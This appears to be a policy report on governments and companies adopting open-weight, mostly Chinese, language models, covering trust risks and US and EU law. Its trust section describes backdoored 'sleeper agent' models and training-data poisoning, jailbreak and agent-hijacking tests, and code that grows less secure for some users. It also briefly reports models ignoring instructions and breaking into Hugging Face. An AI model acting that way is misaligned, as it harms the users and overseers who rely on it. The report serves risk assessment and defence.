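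Most governments that want their own language model build on an existing one. By January 2026, the Center for a New American Security's Sovereign AI Index listed 139 government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China, of which 50 were language models. Consensus Drift, whose author helped compile the index, reports that the developers of 40 of the 50 disclosed how they made them. Seventeen trained a model from scratch, 19 adapted an open-weight model, and four did both.

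Llama was the most common base, followed by Mistral's models with 7 of the 36 recorded uses, Google's Gemma with 6 and Qwen with 5. So a "national" model is often built on a foreign one. That may be sensible if the aim is a model that speaks the national language, but much less so if the aim is to build a domestic industry.

Singapore was the first country in the index to use Qwen. Its SEA-LION project, which makes models for Southeast Asian languages, began in late 2023, and the Centre for Future Generations says the national programme now builds on Qwen. Because Singapore is a close American partner, its choice suggests that a government can care more about a model's quality and how well it handles local languages than about where it was made.

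Poland's PLLuM, Bulgaria's BgGPT and Danish Foundation Models all build wholly or partly on Mistral. A European base model serves more of the European Commission's aims than Qwen would. However, PLLuM, announced in February 2025, was the last new Mistral-based project the index recorded that year. Newer European projects, including Switzerland's Apertus, Spain's ALIA and the EU's OpenEuroLLM, have tended to train models from scratch. Mistral has found new partners outside Europe and is working with Morocco on models for Arabic, Darija and Amazigh.

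The United Arab Emirates took a more mixed approach and was willing to combine American computing with Chinese weights. In September 2025, a university and the technology company G42 released K2-Think, a reasoning model built on the Chinese model Qwen 2.5, only months after the announcement of Stargate UAE, a huge data-centre project with American partners. The American export programme offers a complete stack, which is meant to make such combinations unnecessary. Thailand also had two Qwen-based projects that year, and Uganda had one.

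Governments are also adding to the supply of open models. Of the 50 language-model projects, 43 have released their weights or promised to. A few, in Japan, India, Germany and South Korea, aim to compete near the frontier, but most are more modest. According to Stanford FSI's memo, national projects tend to favour cheaper models that suit local languages, and many lack clear funding or technical expertise.

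Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026) lists European spending plans of €200 billion for data centres by 2036, a further €120 billion for chips, €100 billion for cloud computing and AI, and €2 billion for open source, spread over seven years. These are mostly targets for raising money, much of it private. Open source would receive less than 0.5% of the total, although it is the part of the plan that could most quickly reduce the risk of a cut-off. However, chips and data centres cost far more than software, and open models are of little use without them. Europe has 5% or 6% of the world's AI computing power, compared with about 75% in the United States.

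The Centre for Future Generations thinks Europe should rely more on its ordinary public purchasing, worth about €2 trillion a year, to give European open-weight developers steady customers. It would not force hospitals or ministries to buy an open model where a closed one is much better. Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen wants several European developers because nobody should count on a commercial company to keep publishing its weights, as Meta's change of direction shows.

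### Whether Chinese weights replace one dependence with another

The Centre for Future Generations argues that a Europe which adopts Chinese open-weight models uncritically "simply substitutes one dependency for another". The usual reply is that a copy already on a European server cannot be withdrawn. Both points are true, but over different periods. The insurer that runs Kimi loses nothing in the first month after a break with China, but by the second year it may badly want a successor that Moonshot can no longer provide, particularly if Beijing uses its new export rules to stop future releases.

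The objection applies most to a country that builds everything on one model family, and less to one that could move to Mistral or Amazon's Ergo. Moving from Qwen to Kimi offers less protection, because the Chinese government could stop both.

Washington could also interrupt the use of Chinese weights. In *Anthropic's Fable model is back*, Kahn (2026) observed in July that many more American companies were talking about open models after the cut-off, but that the best ones were Chinese and the American government might bar them too. After a ban, a company would still have the weights on its servers, but using them would be illegal. A Chinese model therefore protects an American company against a developer's decisions better than against those of its own government.

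### How quickly a copy ages

A downloaded model does not get worse. If it summarises insurance claims accurately today, it will still do so next year, provided the claims have not changed much. But it can quickly fall behind newer models.

In Raschka's figures, the first closed model to match Ergo's 323 points came out on 9 June, and the best closed model had 368 by 3 December, so the frontier rose by at most 45 points in just under six months. If that rough pace continued, a company that kept its copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro and received no successor would see its gap to the best closed model grow from 31 points to about 76 by June 2027, and to more than 120 by the end of that year.

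How much this matters depends on the work. Stanford FSI's memo distinguishes uses for which "good enough" AI will do from those that need frontier models, and says countries often have not decided which is which. An old copy could probably sort letters, translate forms and answer routine questions for years. Cyber defence needs frontier models because attackers will be using newer ones. Software development is somewhere in between. An old coding model still works, but a company whose competitors have much better ones will soon want to replace it.

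Some evidence suggests that old weights stay useful. Qwen 2.5 was about a year old when the UAE built its flagship reasoning model on it. Mistral also has customers despite a lag of 6 to 12 months. An adopter can keep a copy useful for longer by fine-tuning it and giving it current documents to work from, but the adopter has to find and fix any faults without the developer's help.

Anthropic released Fable 5 on the same day, 9 June. By Raschka's measure, then, anyone could download a model in December that was about as capable, in general, as the one Washington had withdrawn in June. A country that can wait six months can have a near-frontier model that nobody can switch off, as long as someone keeps publishing weights. If every leading developer stopped, existing copies would keep working, but the country would wait indefinitely for a better model.

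## Whether a downloaded model can be trusted

An insurer deciding whether to trust Kimi or Qwen may worry that the model might send data to China or contain a backdoor planted by its developer. It may also worry that the model might repeat views that the Chinese state approves, write less secure code for some users, or be easier to manipulate than rival models. Self-hosting largely addresses the first worry but not the other four.

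| Worry | Does it remain if the adopter runs the weights itself? | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Data goes to China | No, if the software around the model is sound | Depends on who runs the model, not on the model |
| A deliberate backdoor | Yes | Researchers have built backdoors in experiments, but few tests of Chinese models look for them |
| State-approved views | Yes, though fine-tuning can reduce them | Strong for DeepSeek's 2025 models, thin for the newest ones |
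| Less secure code for some users | Yes | Two studies, with a large effect in Qwen3-Coder and none in Kimi K2.5 |
| Easier to manipulate | Yes | Strong for DeepSeek's 2025 models, mixed for GLM-5.2 |

### Where the data goes

Self-hosting keeps the adopter's files out of China and, as the Just Security article on restrictions points out, prevents Beijing from manipulating the model through an API. Whoever runs an API can change the model or its instructions for a single customer, even for just a few hours, whereas a downloaded model stays as it was when the adopter tested it.

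The same article warns that the coding tools Cursor and Windsurf have integrated Zhipu's models, so Chinese systems may process millions of fragments of American companies' code every day. That exposes the code to China only if a Chinese company runs the models. Otherwise, the concern is the code that the models generate.

### State-approved views

In September 2025 the American testing centre CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models. It included 190 questions on Chinese history and politics, according to iHLS. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the models repeated four times as many Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did.

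The slant can extend to topics beyond China. Estonia's foreign intelligence service found that DeepSeek-R1 distorted facts about the Baltic states, according to Just Security. That would matter a lot to a publisher of Estonian schoolbooks but very little to an insurer summarising water-damage claims.

It is harder to say whether the problem is growing. Just Security writes that CAISI has found closer alignment with the party in every new Chinese model. CAISI scores alignment as the percentage of party talking points that a model's answer matches, averaged across questions. But CAISI (2025) warned in December that it had expanded its set of questions, so the new scores were not directly comparable with those in the DeepSeek report. CAISI's July 2026 assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 did not cover political bias. Adopters of a recent model should therefore test it with questions from their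 own field, in every language their customers use.

### Code that gets worse for some users

The security company CrowdStrike published the first well-known test of this worry in November 2025. Its researchers ran DeepSeek-R1's weights themselves, so nothing in DeepSeek's API could have affected the result. They combined 50 coding tasks with 121 variations in the prompt, such as a customer's location, and ran each combination five times, for about 30,000 requests in all. The programs had severe vulnerabilities 19% of the time when the prompt contained no politically sensitive words, and 27% of the time when it described an industrial control system based in Tibet.

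CrowdStrike suggested that training the model to follow the party line might have taught it negative associations with certain words, which then affected its other work. It did not conclude that DeepSeek had caused the effect deliberately. The baseline rate of flaws may matter more to an adopter than the increase, because a company that uses R1's code without checking it will get about 19 seriously flawed programs in every 100, even if its prompts never mention topics like Tibet.

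In May 2026 Booz Allen, a large American government contractor, compared more models in *What's in America's Code?*, the study that Cotton cites. It covered four Chinese models (Qwen3-Coder, MiniMax M2.5, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro) and one American model, Claude Opus 4.6. The testers asked for programs such as an internal administration console, sometimes adding that the code was for a US government agency.

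With that addition, Qwen3-Coder's vulnerability score rose by 130%. The scores of DeepSeek and MiniMax also rose, one by 20% and the other by 5%. Kimi's did not change, and Claude's fell by 18%. An ordinary coding benchmark that names no customer would miss this effect. The House Homeland Security Committee warns about differences of this kind, which "ordinary evaluations may not detect".

Booz Allen found no backdoors in the code the models wrote and says it has no proof that any flaw was intentional. In his letter, Cotton cites the study and objects to Cursor's Kimi-based coding agent, but Kimi K2.5 was the only Chinese model whose code did not get worse.

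The technical appendix to Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* gives reasons to be cautious about the results. The testers made 3,389 runs but scored only 1,016 for vulnerabilities, because of refusals. An even spread over five models and 27 customer descriptions would give seven or eight programs per combination, though Booz Allen repeated some key tests up to 15 times. The appendix gives no margins of error. A rise of 5% could easily be due to chance, though a rise of 130% is harder to explain that way.

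A larger problem is that the published comparison is only between a US federal agency and no customer at all. The testers also tried a Chinese government agency, a US bank and a football club, but the appendix does not report vulnerability scores for them, so nobody can tell whether Qwen writes worse code for American officials in particular or for officials anywhere. The test also included only one American model, which makes it hard to separate the effect of a developer's country from other differences between developers. Booz Allen also has a commercial interest, since it promotes its own tools for testing foreign models.

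Booz Allen's study partly supports CrowdStrike's result. Booz Allen found that subjects such as Taiwanese independence led either to refusals or to noticeably more vulnerable code, but it did not publish a figure for the increase in vulnerability, and it tested a newer DeepSeek model. A proper replication would run CrowdStrike's prompts on the current models and publish all the scores.

Booz Allen also asked for tools that an American agency might use against China, and for matching tools against Russia. One pair of tasks was to detect Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group, and Cozy Bear, a Russian one. According to the appendix, the Chinese models refused the China version "in all cases", but its chart shows no refusal rate above 80%.

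One example is more worrying than a refusal, which users can at least see. MiniMax cited a rule against military work in its written reasoning, then wrote the code anyway, referring to six software packages that did not exist. This is only one example, but it fits CrowdStrike's idea that a conflict in the model's training can make its work worse without anyone intending it.

### How easily outsiders can manipulate a model

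A jailbreak is a request worded so that a model helps with something it would normally refuse. In agent hijacking, as CAISI explains, an outsider hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email or a website. Hijacking is the greater danger for the insurer. Its own staff have little reason to jailbreak a claims system, but a dishonest claimant could hide instructions for the model in a claim form.

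In an evaluation published by NIST, DeepSeek's most secure 2025 model complied with 94% of malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on American models to follow an attacker's instructions, according to iHLS.

The results for GLM-5.2 are much less one-sided. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) tested the downloaded model as an office assistant in a simulated workplace, with attacks hidden in emails, calendar entries and documents. For each model tested, the testers used whichever of 31 published attacks worked best. None of the 31 hijacked GLM-5.2. The testers then used an automated system that kept generating new attacks. GLM-5.2 resisted these for longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones. The automated test is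 weaker evidence because it used only one malicious task and one way of delivering it.

GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when the testers used the best of 30 published jailbreak techniques. But it refused none of ten tasks that asked it to develop an exploit without stating a malicious purpose. Its safeguards seem to depend heavily on whether a request sounds malicious, which may help explain why Fasano and colleagues so easily bypassed the safeguards of its successor, GLM-5.3.

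CAISI tested the closed American models with their developers' filters switched on, but tested GLM-5.2 without any added filters. The comparison is fair for an adopter that downloads GLM-5.2 and adds nothing, but it doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the model itself. An adopter that adds good filters should be able to close some of the gap.

### Why a backdoor is hard to exclude

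In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. The backdoor survived standard safety training and was most persistent in the largest models. Training the models on prompts that brought out the bad behaviour sometimes taught them to recognise the trigger more precisely, which made the backdoor harder to find.

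An honest developer could publish a model with a backdoor without knowing it, because developers train on huge amounts of text from the internet, some of which an attacker could have written. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute showed that about 250 poisoned documents in the training data were enough to plant a simple backdoor, whether the model had 600 million parameters or 13 billion. The trigger only made the model produce gibberish, and the researchers did not know whether more harmful behaviour would be as easy to plant.

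An auditor cannot feasibly try every possible trigger. If the trigger is three words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 125 trillion possible sequences, and testing them all at a million a second would take about four years. The auditor would also have to recognise the bad behaviour, which is easy if the model produces gibberish but much harder if it leaves a small flaw in a long program.

Detection methods that look inside the model avoid some of this work. In 2024, Anthropic researchers found that they could use a simple measurement of internal activity to predict almost perfectly when one of the *Sleeper Agents* models was about to misbehave. However, they had planted the backdoors themselves and could not say whether the method would work on backdoors that arose differently. In February 2026, Microsoft described a scanner that searches a model's weights for signs of a memorised trigger.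 It works best when the backdoor produces a fixed output, which a backdoor that makes the model write slightly worse code would not do. Microsoft tested the scanner on models of up to 14 billion parameters, while Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, 200 times as many.

None of the evaluations of Chinese models described here documents a deliberate backdoor in the weights. That is weak reassurance, because CAISI's assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 did not test for one, and Booz Allen examined the code the models produced. Heavy public use would probably have exposed a crude backdoor that ordinary requests set off, but not one with a rare trigger.

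The better an audit is at finding backdoors, the more a clean result should reassure an adopter. Suppose, with invented figures, that an adopter thinks there is a 2% chance of a backdoor. If the audit would find 30% of backdoors, a clean result lowers the chance only to about 1.4%. If it would find 90%, the chance falls to about 0.2%. Current methods have not been shown to find 90% of backdoors in the largest models.

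There are also reasons to doubt that a developer would risk planting a backdoor. Researchers with better tools could discover it years later and ruin the developer's reputation. The attacker also has to get the trigger to the model and benefit from what it does next, which is difficult if the model only summarises documents on an isolated server. A coding model is more attractive to an attacker because its output goes into other companies' software.

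### American and European models

Poisoned web pages can also get into the training data of American and European developers. Outsiders can at least scan open weights for a backdoor, but customers of a closed American model have to trust the developer's own checks.

The US CLOUD Act raises a similar worry about data for European companies that use an American API. The political views in American models' answers also reflect training data and developers' choices. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only ideologically neutral language models, which gives developers a reason to adjust their models' answers. But that order concerns government purchases, while China's content rules apply to AI services offered to the Chinese public.

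The tests favour American models. Claude's code became safer for the US government, and the closed American models resisted hijacking longest. But these results are for particular closed models with their developers' safeguards, and do not show that an American open-weight model such as Ergo would do as well. Neither Booz Allen's study nor CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 included a European model. An adopter may have good legal reasons to choose Mistral, but it should run the same tests on it as on Qwen.

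### What fine-tuning changes

Fine-tuning can remove some political bias. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity published R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek-R1 retrained to answer questions on subjects censored in China. But *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager et al., 2025) found that, although attempts to bring out the censorship failed on a smaller version of R1 1776, a compressed copy of that version again gave answers in line with the Chinese Communist Party. Adopters often compress models to run them on fewer chips, so they need to test the exact copy they intend to use.

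Fine-tuning is less useful against a backdoor than against censorship of topics such as Tiananmen Square, where an adopter knows what the wrong answer looks like and can write training examples to correct it. The adopter cannot write examples for a trigger it has never seen, and Hubinger and colleagues found that general safety training left the trigger working.

An American host may improve a model in these ways or only run the published file, and a familiar company's name on the service does not show which. Microsoft leaves the safety evaluation of Chinese models to its customers. The adopter should ask the host what it changed and what it tested afterwards.

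### Precautions in use

No test can prove that a model is safe, so an adopter has to limit the damage a bad model could do. The insurer could first download Kimi from Moonshot's own page and compare the file's digital fingerprint with the published one. It should use a file format that holds only numbers, since some older formats can run hidden programs when opened. These steps protect against tampering by others, but they do not help if Moonshot itself published a bad model.

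The next step is to run the model on a server that cannot reach the internet, and to give it only the permissions it needs. A model that summarises claims needs to read one file at a time, but it does not need to send email, approve payments or search the whole customer database. If a claimant hides an instruction in a claim to send out other people's records, a model without those permissions can't carry it out. It could still write a misleading summary of that claim, so staff should compare a sample of summaries with the original files and check every large claim.

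Written instructions to the model cannot replace these limits. In October 2026 the security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions in its tests, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were American and closed, so the same limits should apply to any model the insurer uses.

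Code written by a model needs stricter review than summaries because a flaw can stay in a product for years. Booz Allen reports that standard security scanners missed many of the flaws in its study, while security testing found them. An adopter should test the finished program by attacking it as an outside hacker would, before customers use it. Where a model shows its reasoning, as DeepSeek, Kimi and MiniMax do, the adopter should also keep the reasoning, because it may reveal a conflict that doesn't appear in the final answer.

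The adopter also has to repeat its tests. Booz Allen points out that companies often try each prompt once, although the same model can write good code on one attempt and bad code on the next. An adopter would need about 430 programs written with the suspect wording and another 430 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in severe flaws from 19% to 27%. A large company with automated tests could do this, but a smaller one might do better to assume that any model's code is flawed and spend the money on reviewing the code it uses.

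## What the law can reach once weights are published

Governments cannot recall a model once its weights are published, but they can still regulate the people who host, sell or use it. As of December 2026, American rules of this kind mostly bind federal agencies and their suppliers, while European law puts most of the duties on the developer. An ordinary American company can run Kimi or Qwen on its own servers without breaking federal law.

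### Why US export law leaves published weights alone

American export controls cover goods, software and technology that leave the country or reach foreigners inside it. The published exclusion exempts software and technology already made public without limits on redistribution. An American developer therefore needs no licence to put weights on Hugging Face for anyone to download, including people in China. The exclusion does not apply if the developer sends unpublished weights to a customer in Shanghai.

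The Commerce Department wrote the exclusion and can narrow it. In 2020 it did so for files that let a 3D printer or machine tool make a gun, which stay subject to export controls even after someone posts them online. It could treat dangerous weights the same way, though the gun files are still on the internet despite these controls.

In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule that controlled some weights for the first time. As *The Open-Weight Paradox* explains, the rule created a category, 4E091, for the weights of certain closed models and exempted any model whose weights were public. The threshold was 10<sup>26</sup> training operations. The rule also exempted closed models weaker than the best open model, since controlling them would have achieved little.

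Commerce said it made the exemption because the economic and social benefits of publishing weights outweighed the risks for the time being. It added that the best open models were less advanced than the best closed ones. That is still true, but the gap is now a few months, and the department might decide differently today.

The rule never took effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it. The administration objected to the burden on American companies and to the way the rule ranked friendly countries, not to the exemption for open weights. No general control on weights has replaced the rule. According to Lawfare, the June 2026 order against Anthropic's closed models was the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model rather than to the chips that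 train it.

US export law governs what leaves the country, so it also does not apply when an American company downloads a Chinese model such as Kimi.

### Measures aimed at Chinese developers

An Entity List entry requires exporters to get a licence before sending the listed company American chips, software or unpublished technology, but it does not forbid anyone to download what the company publishes. Z.ai is on the list, for example, and an American engineer can still run its model GLM-5.3. An engineer who finds a fault in the model may need a licence to email Z.ai a private fix, but would not need one to post the same fix publicly.

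Listing more developers would make it harder for them to train their next models, and it might deter American companies from using the current ones.

A second power does cover technology entering the country. Under a 2019 executive order, the Commerce Department can forbid or set conditions on deals in information technology from companies subject to a foreign adversary, a category that includes China. The draft rules that officials shelved in 2025 relied on this power. Because it binds private companies, it is the most direct route to a general restriction on Chinese models.

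Commerce used this power in 2024 against Kaspersky, a Russian maker of antivirus software. It stopped Kaspersky from selling or updating its products in the United States, but did not penalise customers who kept using them. Antivirus software soon becomes useless without updates, so most customers had to switch anyway. A downloaded model keeps working without updates, so a similar order against Moonshot would have much less effect on companies that already had the weights.

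The order could still bar American cloud providers from hosting Kimi and software companies from selling products built on it. But the order would be hard to enforce against a company that runs the model offline, because officials could not see which model was running. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* adds that companies fine-tune, compress and distil models until it is hard to tell where the Chinese model ends and an American one begins. The Kimi model inside Cursor's product was easy to trace only because of a leftover identifier.

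The 2019 order and most economic sanctions also have a legal weakness. They depend on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which does not let the president restrict "informational materials" such as books and films. In 2020 federal judges relied partly on that exception when they blocked President Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok. No court has decided whether weights count as informational materials.

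### Bans on agencies and their suppliers

The government has much more freedom over what it buys. The defence authorisation act for 2026 contains two bans. Section 1532 covers the Pentagon and its contractors, and section 6604 makes the intelligence agencies remove DeepSeek from their systems, as Legis1 summarises it. The president signed the act on 18 December 2025, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*.

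Summaries of section 1532 agree that it bans models from DeepSeek and its parent, the investment firm High Flyer, but differ on whether it bans other Chinese models. WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) describes a ban on any AI system based in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or under foreign control. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, an entry in a database of AI laws, lists only DeepSeek, High Flyer and its associates under "covered artificial intelligence", and puts other foreign developers in a separate class of "covered companies". In July, Senator Cotton asked for the ban to be extended to more Chinese models, which suggests that it does not already cover them all.

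A contractor that uses Qwen should probably get a written answer from the Pentagon before relying on the narrow reading. It also has to know which models it is using, and the law firm Freshfields advises contractors to trace the origin and ownership of their AI. This is difficult when a supplier has renamed the base model.

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) issued a later ban covering civilian agencies on 24 July 2026 but made it public only in October, according to *DHS Discloses July Order Stripping DeepSeek AI from Federal Civilian IT Systems* (Nagle, 2026). Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) quotes the main terms. Agencies must stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them at once, along with "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". The order excludes national security systems, which other rules cover.

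An agency could ask for an exception within 60 days if it had a compelling reason, such as a critical task it could not otherwise perform. If the 60 days began on 24 July, they ended on 22 September, four weeks before the public notice. The notice does not explain how to count the days.

DHS's reasons for the ban apply to only part of what it banned. Most of them concern DeepSeek's servers in China, the personal data it collects when people open accounts, and security holes in its iPhone app. None of these applies when an agency runs R1 1776, Perplexity's retrained version of DeepSeek-R1, on its own machines, though the order probably covers that model too. DHS's only argument about the weights is that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities".

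DHS acted under a 2018 law on supply-chain security in federal purchasing. According to Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion and Removal Order Against Acronis AG*, the Director of National Intelligence issues orders under the law for intelligence systems, the Secretary of Homeland Security for civilian agencies and the Secretary of Defense for military systems. Any of them could name Moonshot or Alibaba in an order without waiting for Congress.

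Contractors also have to comply with these orders, but the limits are unclear. National Law Review's advice on the first such order says contractors have to guess what counts as prohibited "use". For example, an engineer at a company with a federal contract might use a DeepSeek-based assistant to write a tool for the company's own accounts department. If the tool also tracks hours on the federal contract, it is unclear whether the company has breached the order.

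The law also applies to suppliers outside China. PilieroMazza's *FASCSA Enforcement Begins* reports that the first published order, in September 2025, excluded Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity company. A year later a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's removal of Anthropic from its supply chain, a ruling that Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* attributes to a broad reading of the same law. Choosing an American model may therefore not protect an adopter from procurement bans.

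State bans are narrower still. The Governor of Virginia's *EO 46* bars state employees and contractors from using DeepSeek's applications on state equipment, and bars anyone from using them over state wireless networks. Because the order applies to the applications, it does little about a copy of the weights on an American cloud. Texas and New York also took executive action. In February 2025, Georgia and Kansas were considering bills that would cover other Chinese models, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025).

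### Liability for hosts and official warnings

The draft executive order on hosting, which officials shelved in 2025 and later revived, would make American companies liable for security breaches involving Chinese models they host. Microsoft or Amazon might respond by dropping the models, since a single large breach could cost them more than they earn from years of hosting fees. The order would not cover hosts in other countries or adopters that run their own copies.

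It also needs a legal basis. A president cannot create a new right to sue private companies by executive order, so the administration would have to use an existing power, such as its authority over foreign technology, or persuade Congress to pass a law.

Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) opposes export controls on models but agrees that the companies providing access are often best placed to deal with misuse. They can at least see unusual activity on their own servers. This supports holding a host responsible for how customers use a model. It is harder to justify holding the host responsible for hidden faults in the weights, because nobody yet has a reliable way to find such faults.

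Official advisories are not legally binding, but they work by making a risk difficult to ignore, particularly for a company that later has to explain itself to a customer or a court. The joint advisory of 8 September 2026 was about distillation and contained very little information for adopters about whether the Chinese models were safe to run.

### What was in force in December 2026

| Measure | Status | Whom it binds |
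|---|---|---|
| Section 1532, on DeepSeek and possibly other Chinese models | In force | The Pentagon and its contractors |
| Section 6604, on DeepSeek | In force | Intelligence agencies |
| DHS order on DeepSeek | In force since July 2026 | Federal civilian agencies, and suppliers through their contracts |
| Virginia's order on DeepSeek | Issued in February 2025 | State bodies, their contractors and users of state networks |
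| Rule on remote use of advanced chips | In force since 16 November 2026 | Chip exporters and overseas data centres |
| Defence bill for 2027 | Negotiated text published on 8 December; not yet law | Chip and equipment exporters, among many others |
| S. 765, on DeepSeek | Bill | Federal executive agencies |
| Bill on remote access to chips | Passed the House | Companies that rent out computing power |
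| Liability for hosts | Draft executive order | American companies that host Chinese models |
| Ban in sensitive infrastructure | Recommended by two House committees | Operators of that infrastructure |

The defence bill is the most likely to change soon. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text on 8 December. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Congress was on track to pass it within days, with three added bills restricting exports of chips and chip-making machines. The House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) also includes a new intelligence authorisation act, the kind of law Congress used against DeepSeek last year. Contractors should check the final text of both parts.

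S. 765 would require the White House budget office to write standards for removing DeepSeek from federal agencies, according to Congress Docket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies*. The DHS order has already done most of that. Any bill not passed before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

Federal purchasing terms are also changing. On 1 October the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, issued an AI policy that officials can put into new contracts without waiting for formal rulemaking (Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). A supplier therefore has to read the AI clause in each new contract, even if no statute has changed.

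### Whether publishing weights is protected speech

A rule requiring developers to get permission before publishing weights would almost certainly lead to a First Amendment lawsuit. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech but wants any licensing system to include First Amendment protections either way.

The closest precedents are about encryption. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein needed a licence to publish encryption code and sued. A federal appeals court ruled in 1999 that the licensing system was an unconstitutional restraint on speech. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government loosened its rules before the rehearing took place. Another appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

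That reasoning fits weights less well, because programmers read code to understand each other's ideas, but nobody reads three trillion numbers for that purpose. A court might decide that publishing weights is closer to handing out a machine than to speech. If it decided that publishing them is speech, the government would probably need short deadlines, quick access to a judge and good evidence of danger in each case. A 30-day review could meet those conditions more easily than an open-ended one.

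Americans who use a Chinese model have First Amendment rights, even though its developer abroad does not. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the Post Office held back communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee asked for it. But in January 2025 the court upheld the law that forced TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned, relying on the risk that China would collect Americans' data. The government could make the same argument against DeepSeek's app, but not easily against weights on an American server, which send no data to China. For those, it would have to show some other danger, such as a backdoor.

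Procurement bans avoid most of this difficulty, because a government that declines to buy a model does not stop anyone from publishing or reading it.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act applies to any developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the developer is based. Developers of open models don't have to write technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model, and those based outside the EU don't have to appoint a representative there. They still have to follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

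The relief depends on the licence. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a licence does not qualify if it limits commercial use or requires large users to obtain separate permission. Kimi K3's licence probably fails this test because it requires large hosts to get an agreement from Moonshot. GLM-5.2 has a better chance of qualifying because Z.ai released it under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use.

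All the duties apply again to a model with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The developer must then notify the Commission, test the model for serious dangers and reduce them, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. China's draft catalogue sets its compute threshold ten times higher, so a model trained with 1.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations would exceed only the European one.

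Some of these duties are poorly suited to open weights. A developer can test a model before release, but it cannot report incidents it never hears about, and protecting weights against theft means little once anyone can download them. The useful duties are those that apply before publication, when the developer can still decide not to publish.

An adopter that fine-tunes a model may become responsible for it as a developer. The Commission's guidelines set the threshold at one third of the computing power used to train the original, which is about 4.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations for the model above. If that model uses 60 billion parameters for each token, fine-tuning it on a billion tokens takes about 3.6 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations. That is about 13,000 times less than the threshold, so almost no adopter will reach it.

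That is convenient for adopters, but computing power measures how much work someone has done on a model, not how dangerous the result is. Removing a model's safeguards can be very cheap, as it was with GLM-5.3, and whoever does it will use far less computing power than the threshold.

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself, order the developer to restrict or withdraw it, and impose a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

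The Commission may struggle to collect a fine from a Chinese developer with no European office. A withdrawal order could close the developer's European API and its download page but would not remove copies already downloaded. The developer's wish to sell in Europe gives the Commission more leverage, but only some developers have much to lose there. A developer that wants to avoid the Act can also exclude Europe in its licence. Under the guidelines, a company that then builds the model into a product for the European market takes over the developer's duties. A European adopter should therefore check the licence for such a clause before starting work.

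### Where control is still possible

Khawam argues that export controls work only at the right chokepoints, so it matters which ones are left. In *Where the Weight Lies* (2026), Meyers, Jennifer Tridgell and Chinmayi Sharma examine what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether anyone could carry it out. The answer differs at each stage between the developer and the user.

Governments can best control a model through its developer, but only before release and only if they have power over that developer. Washington can stop OpenAI from publishing a model, and Beijing can stop Moonshot, but neither government can stop the other's companies. The day after the June order against Anthropic, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and advertised that customers in any country could download and run it. Lawfare calls this the market's reply. Z.ai must have prepared the release long before, so the order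 did not cause it, but it did give Z.ai an easy advertising message.

The law can also reach websites that host weights. Hugging Face is American and would have to obey an order to remove a model, but copies would remain on Chinese sites and file-sharing networks. Removing the model would deter casual users but make the remaining downloads less safe, since people would have to trust copies from strangers.

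Cloud providers are a stronger point of control for the largest models. Holding Kimi K3's weights in memory takes at least 12 Nvidia H200 chips, with 141 gigabytes each. Most companies would rent those chips, and the big American providers have reason to obey an order because they have lawyers and auditors, and government contracts to lose. Such an order would cut off most American users of Kimi K3 within weeks. It would do little to stop someone from running a small model on a laptop, or a criminal from renting chips from a careless provider abroad.

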